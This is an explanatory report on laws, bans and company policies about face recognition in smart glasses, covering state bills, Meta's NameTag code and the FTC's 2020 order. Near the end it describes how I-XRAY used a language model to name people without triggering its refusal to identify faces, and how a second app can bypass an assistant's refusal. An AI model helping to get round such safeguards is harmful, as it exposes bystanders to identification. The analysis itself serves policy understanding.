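Pennsylvania's HB 2603, as introduced by state representative Joe Ciresi in June 2026, would require a visible indicator on wearable devices that can record. It would also forbid people to record someone without their knowledge if the indicator was missing or disabled, according to Tech Newsday's *Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to display recording indicators* (2026). Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights* reports that shops would have to tell buyers about the state's recording laws. No national rule requires recording lights, according to the same article.

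By October the bill had become much broader, and the version that a House committee approved would also prohibit devices from using a nonuser's biometric data to identify them, Sataua reports. It is the only one of the three state bills that deals with naming strangers. The ban should apply even if the glasses delete the image immediately, because it covers the act of identifying someone from their face.

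A manufacturer could argue that the ban doesn't cover the 57 passengers, because a scan that finds no match uses a stranger's biometric data without identifying her. Without an exception for consent, the ban would also stop a blind man's glasses from recognising a friend who agreed to join his gallery, since she is a nonuser too. Ciresi chairs the committee that approved the bill, so its approval is weak evidence of the bill's chances elsewhere. The bill does not appear to have become law before the legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, when unfinished bills lapse.

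Louisiana passed a law, HB 410, that requires people wearing smart glasses to tell the others in a direct conversation when they are recording or transcribing it, but not to ask for consent. According to LexisNexis's summary, the version that the state's House passed in the spring let people sue for damages and legal fees. It made exceptions for public meetings, for gathering evidence and for people recording in their own homes, and it did not apply to anyone outside the conversation. The Louisiana Press Association still feared that it would hinder reporting.

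Louisiana's law mentions transcription, which software can do without keeping the audio. The state has therefore accepted that analysing someone can call for a warning even when nobody saves a recording. But the law applies this idea only to what people say. It does not require a wearer to notify a stranger before silently looking up her face, because the two are not in a conversation.

### Courts, schools and exam rooms

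Some institutions have banned the glasses altogether instead of trying to distinguish between uses. In July 2026 New York became the first state to prohibit AI smart glasses in all its state courthouses, according to Workplace Privacy Report (2026), a blog by employment lawyers. The courts service of England and Wales announced in August that it would confiscate them at the door. Utah passed a law, HB 42, against using them in schools, and exam rooms have their own restrictions. LexisNexis counted at least ten states with bills on smart glasses by the spring, most of them about schools.

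These bans are mostly meant to protect witnesses and pupils and to prevent cheating in exams. They also protect anonymity, because a guard can enforce them without knowing what the software is doing. The table compares them with the state bills.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover identification? | Does it cover a frame that the glasses analyse but don't save? |
|---|---|---|---|
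| California SB 1130 | Vetoed | No | Only if the device sends it to someone else |
| Pennsylvania HB 2603 | Approved by a committee, apparently not law | Yes | Probably, if the device identifies someone |
| Louisiana HB 410 | Law | No | No, though it covers transcription of speech |
| Utah HB 42 | Law | Yes, inside schools | Yes, inside schools |
| Court bans in New York and in England and Wales | Announced in July and August | Yes, inside court buildings | Yes, inside court buildings |

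A complete ban is also the least flexible rule. A man whose only prescription lenses are in his smart glasses may be unable to see the judge during a hearing, and a blind visitor loses a tool for finding the right courtroom. Courts can allow exceptions in advance because they know who is coming to a hearing and staff can supervise them.

Guards also have to spot the glasses, and the G7 compendium notes that manufacturers are aiming for designs "intentionally indistinguishable from ordinary glasses". A courthouse can make everyone take off their glasses at the security check. A café owner can put up a sign and ask a customer to leave, but is unlikely to inspect every customer's glasses.

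## Limits that manufacturers set for themselves

A manufacturer can prevent identification far more easily than a café owner can, by leaving face recognition out of its glasses and refusing apps that add it. Google did both in 2013 without a court order. Facebook stopped recognising people in photographs in 2021, but by early 2026 it had put face recognition code into the app for its glasses.

### Google Glass and the first NameTag

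In May 2013 eight members of the US Congress asked Google whether Glass would recognise faces. About two weeks later Google announced that it would not approve face recognition apps for Glass "at this time", and would not add the feature itself without strong privacy protections. Its rules for developers barred apps that used the camera or microphone to identify anyone except the wearer, by face or voice, and immediately show personal information about them.

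A small company called FacialNetwork soon tested the policy with an app named NameTag, which has no connection to Meta's feature. The company said the app would compare faces seen through Glass with online profiles, including those on dating sites, and with about 450,000 entries in sex offender registries. In February 2014 Senator Al Franken asked the company to delay the launch. Google's policy kept the app out of the official store, but owners could still install unapproved software by connecting the glasses to a computer.

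NameTag never caught on, though it is hard to say how much Google's policy contributed. Glass cost $1,500, few people wore it, and Google stopped selling it to consumers in January 2015. The policy probably deterred ordinary owners, who rarely install apps by hand. But it applied only to Glass, so it does not bind Google on the camera glasses that Samsung is about to ship.

### A billion deleted faceprints

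Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would stop recognising people in photographs and videos. The company deleted more than a billion faceprints, according to Digital Trends. Jerome Pesenti, then its head of artificial intelligence, wrote that the helpful uses had to be weighed against "growing concerns" about the technology as a whole.

Facebook's decision was only partly voluntary. A judge had approved the $650 million settlement over Tag Suggestions nine months earlier, and Texas sued over the same feature three months after the decision. Still, neither case required Facebook to shut down face recognition worldwide.

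The deletion was also easy to reverse, because Facebook kept the photographs and its recognition software. If computing a faceprint takes a hundredth of a second, a thousand processors could make a billion of them in under three hours. Deleting the faceprints still protected people from thieves and from new uses of the old data.

In 2021 Facebook considered face recognition for its first smart glasses but released them without it. In October 2024 the company, by then called Meta, began testing face recognition again to catch adverts that misused celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts.

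### Meta's NameTag, from memo to patent

The New York Times reported on 13 February 2026 that Meta was working on NameTag and might release it that year. The newspaper had obtained an internal memo written in May 2025 by staff at Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses. The memo said that Meta would launch during a "dynamic political environment", when staff expected the civil society groups most likely to attack the company to be busy with other concerns. According to Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*, the memo also described a plan to offer NameTag first to attendees of a conference for the blind, which Meta did not do in 2025.

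Meta did not deny the project. In a statement that MacRumors (2026) reproduced, it said it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach "if and before we roll anything out". It added that it often heard of interest in such a feature and that similar products already existed. The memo doesn't show that Meta's senior managers had decided to launch the feature, and the plan for the conference suggests that helping blind people was part of the project. But if Meta had been confident that the public would accept the feature, it would have had little reason to wait until its critics were distracted.

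On the day of the report, EPIC (2026), a privacy group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to keep the feature off the market. It sent similar letters to privacy regulators in nine states. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) on 17 March, three senators asked how Meta would get consent from every bystander, how long it would keep their biometric data and whether it would share any with the police. The 64 organisations that signed the Consumer Federation of America's letter that month promised to use "every lever possible" against the company. In April, 75 organisations led by the ACLU called the feature a red line, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026).

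These letters had no legal force, and those who wrote them didn't yet know that much of the code was already on people's phones. WIRED revealed this on 4 June. The version of the app that Meta released the next day contained almost none of the code, apart from a menu label for developers and a dead link to a recognised person's profile. According to The Next Web, Meta did not answer when WIRED asked why it had removed the code and whether it had planned to do so before the story.

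Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, responded to the reporting by writing that the company could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, called the story "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest". Android Authority reports that Ryan Daniels, another Meta representative, said that nothing had shipped to consumers and that there was no central database of faces. A few days later, Stone described the work as "purely exploratory" and said that Meta had made no final decision.

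They were right that no customer could use NameTag. Developers often leave unfinished code switched off in an app, and WIRED itself had reported that the feature was inactive. No one showed that Meta had sent names or faceprints to the phones. But Meta had shipped the models and the recognition code, and they worked when Buchodi started them by hand. That makes both the statement "The feature does not exist" and Bosworth's charge of dishonesty hard to defend. The difference between absent code and inactive code matters to passers-by because Meta can switch on code it has already shipped much faster than it can add missing code, and they would have no way of noticing.

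In their EFF post *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credited public outcry with the code's removal. The timing supports that explanation, though Meta has not confirmed it. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts was less satisfied and told WIRED that removing the code did not undo the decision to ship it. Crockford wanted state legislators to pass privacy laws that let people sue.

In August the US patent office published a Meta application for a system that recognises the people in view, saves a clip whenever one of them does something, and edits the clips into a highlight reel. One example is a dinner party, according to *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026). The application is weak evidence of Meta's current plans. Companies patent many things they never sell, and the office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so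 Meta probably filed this one in early 2025. Recognising people at a dinner party also requires only a small gallery of the guests' faces.

In September, Alvarez and Wahl sued over the development of NameTag. Around the end of October, two Democratic senators opened an inquiry into whether the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and whether Meta trains AI on those images, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. By early December, Meta appeared not to have released NameTag or promised never to release it.

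### Whom the FTC's 2020 order protects

A US privacy order partly limits Meta's choices. In 2019 the government accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of breaking an earlier order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept this stricter one. The FTC's majority called it the agency's first order to address biometric information, according to Ad Law Access (2019). It lasts until at least April 2040.

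Under Part VI of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Meta may not create a faceprint for an "Affected Facial Recognition User" without that person's express consent. It must first explain how it will use the faceprint, in a notice separate from its privacy policy. Meta deleted its old faceprints and would have to make new ones for a NameTag gallery, so this rule could be a serious obstacle.

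But the rule protects fewer people than its wording suggests. An affected user is someone who had Facebook's "Tag Suggestions" setting when the order took effect, or who joined later and received it. A student who has only used Instagram probably never had the setting. Another provision requires new consent when Meta wants to use a faceprint in ways that go well beyond what a user agreed to, but that doesn't help someone whom Meta has never asked for consent.

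A passer-by without an account is not a user under the order, which defines a user as an identified person who gave Meta information to get access to its products. Other parts of the order partly cover her, because they apply to information "from or about an individual consumer", including photographs and biometric data, whether or not that consumer has an account.

| Passer-by | Must Meta get her consent before making a faceprint? | Must Meta assess the risk to her data and describe its practices truthfully? |
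|---|---|---|
| Facebook member who had Tag Suggestions | Yes | Yes |
| Instagram member who never had it | Probably not | Yes |
| Person with no Meta account | No | Probably |

Meta must complete the risk assessment before it introduces a new product. If the product involves biometric data, Meta must write a report on what it will collect, the risks, and any safeguards it rejected and why. The FTC can demand documents, so it could learn what Meta's reviewers wrote about NameTag. Meta might reply that it had not yet introduced anything, because the code was switched off. The order requires a review and safeguards but does not forbid identifying strangers, and passers-by cannot enforce it themselves.

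The FTC later tried to tighten the order. Its *Proposed Decision and Order* would have extended the consent rule to any user whose biometric information Meta had collected for another purpose. That would have helped the Instagram student but not someone without an account. The case timeline in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025) lists a January 2025 decision on the agency's power to make such changes. The FTC does not appear to have adopted them since.

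### When a company breaks its word

The FTC can also act against companies that are not under an order, because federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a manufacturer advertised that its glasses never identify strangers and then secretly switched on face recognition, it would be deceiving its customers, and the FTC could act without finding a passer-by who had read the advert.

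The FTC took similar action in 2021 against Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but had switched it on by default for most of them. Only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union got a choice. The company had also used customers' photographs to develop face recognition for its business clients. It had to delete the resulting algorithm, an unusual penalty at the time, according to JD Supra.

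Deception law works best against secret changes. A company can usually drop a promise openly, at least for data it collects afterwards, and Meta has promised very little. Its statement that it has made "no final decision" leaves it free to decide either way. EPIC went too far when it told the FTC that Meta could not release face recognition glasses without violating the 2020 order. The clause EPIC relied on forbids misrepresenting privacy, and Meta would not be misrepresenting anything if it plainly announced that its glasses name strangers.

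The ban on unfair practices suits passers-by better. It covers substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh, regardless of what the company has said. The FTC relied on it in 2023 when it barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its shops for five years, and many of the shoppers this protected had never agreed to anything. In that case the FTC could point to thousands of false matches, whereas it would have to predict the harm from NameTag. It does not appear to have taken any public action on EPIC's letter.

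### What other companies allow

Other large technology companies have set their own limits, usually for one product or one type of customer. A company can change its rules whenever it likes, so the table includes the date the company announced a rule, where there is one.

| Company | Limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its 2024 policy on generative AI forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Nest cameras and Google Photos can recognise people the owner has named |
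| Apple | Its App Store rules bar apps that compile personal information without the person's consent, even from public databases | Apple's own Photos app groups faces |
| Snap | It says its camera effects detect faces but do not identify them | Software from other companies |
| Amazon | It stopped police use of its Rekognition face-matching service in 2020, at first for a year | Ring doorbells can name visitors |
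| OpenAI | It trained its 2023 image model to refuse to identify people; its 2025 policy forbids face databases without consent | Other companies' models |
| Anthropic | Its 2024 instructions told its assistant, Claude, to act as if "completely face blind" | Discussing a person whom the user has named |

Apple's rule would probably keep an app like I-XRAY out of its store. Amazon has been the least consistent, since it withheld face matching from the police and later sold it to homeowners. The companies' reasons also differ. A doorbell recognises people its owner has named, while a general assistant might receive a picture of anyone.

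Assistants' refusals to identify faces matter most for celebrities and people with a moderate online presence, such as local politicians, and do less to protect ordinary people. A language model can recognise a film star because its training data included many captioned pictures of her, but that data probably included no named photograph of a given passer-by. Without a gallery of named faces to search, the model could only guess at the passer-by's name.

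A blanket refusal also disadvantages blind users. In 2023 Jonathan Mosen, a blind man testing an OpenAI model through the app Be My Eyes, found that the model had stopped describing people's faces to him. He objected that sighted people could see this information for themselves. A blanket refusal also applies to friends as well as strangers.

### Why a refusal does not bind another app

An assistant's refusal to identify someone does not stop other apps from doing so. The glasses send a picture to the phone, and the phone can pass it to any app with permission to use it. If the wearer asks Claude who is in the picture, Claude may decline, but a second app can compute a faceprint from the same picture with freely available software, send it to a face search engine and show the name a moment later.

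I-XRAY shows that a developer can even use a language model without triggering this kind of refusal. A rule against naming people in images would not have stopped I-XRAY, because the model only had to find a name in text, which language models often do for harmless reasons.

Manufacturers are making face recognition apps for smart glasses easier to build. At its 2025 developer conference, Meta announced a toolkit that lets outside companies extend their phone apps to its glasses and use the camera. Meta can forbid face recognition in its terms and cut off developers who break them, but it would have trouble catching them because it cannot see what developers do with pictures on their own servers.

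Under a stricter design, the glasses would blur every face before any app received the picture. No outside app could then recognise anyone, but children's faces would be blurred in the wearer's family videos, and a blind wearer's app could not identify a friend. The manufacturer could supply unblurred pictures only to apps it had checked, much as Google meant to do with Glass. The manufacturer would then have to restrict livestreams as well, because the Harvard students took their pictures from an ordinary Instagram broadcast.
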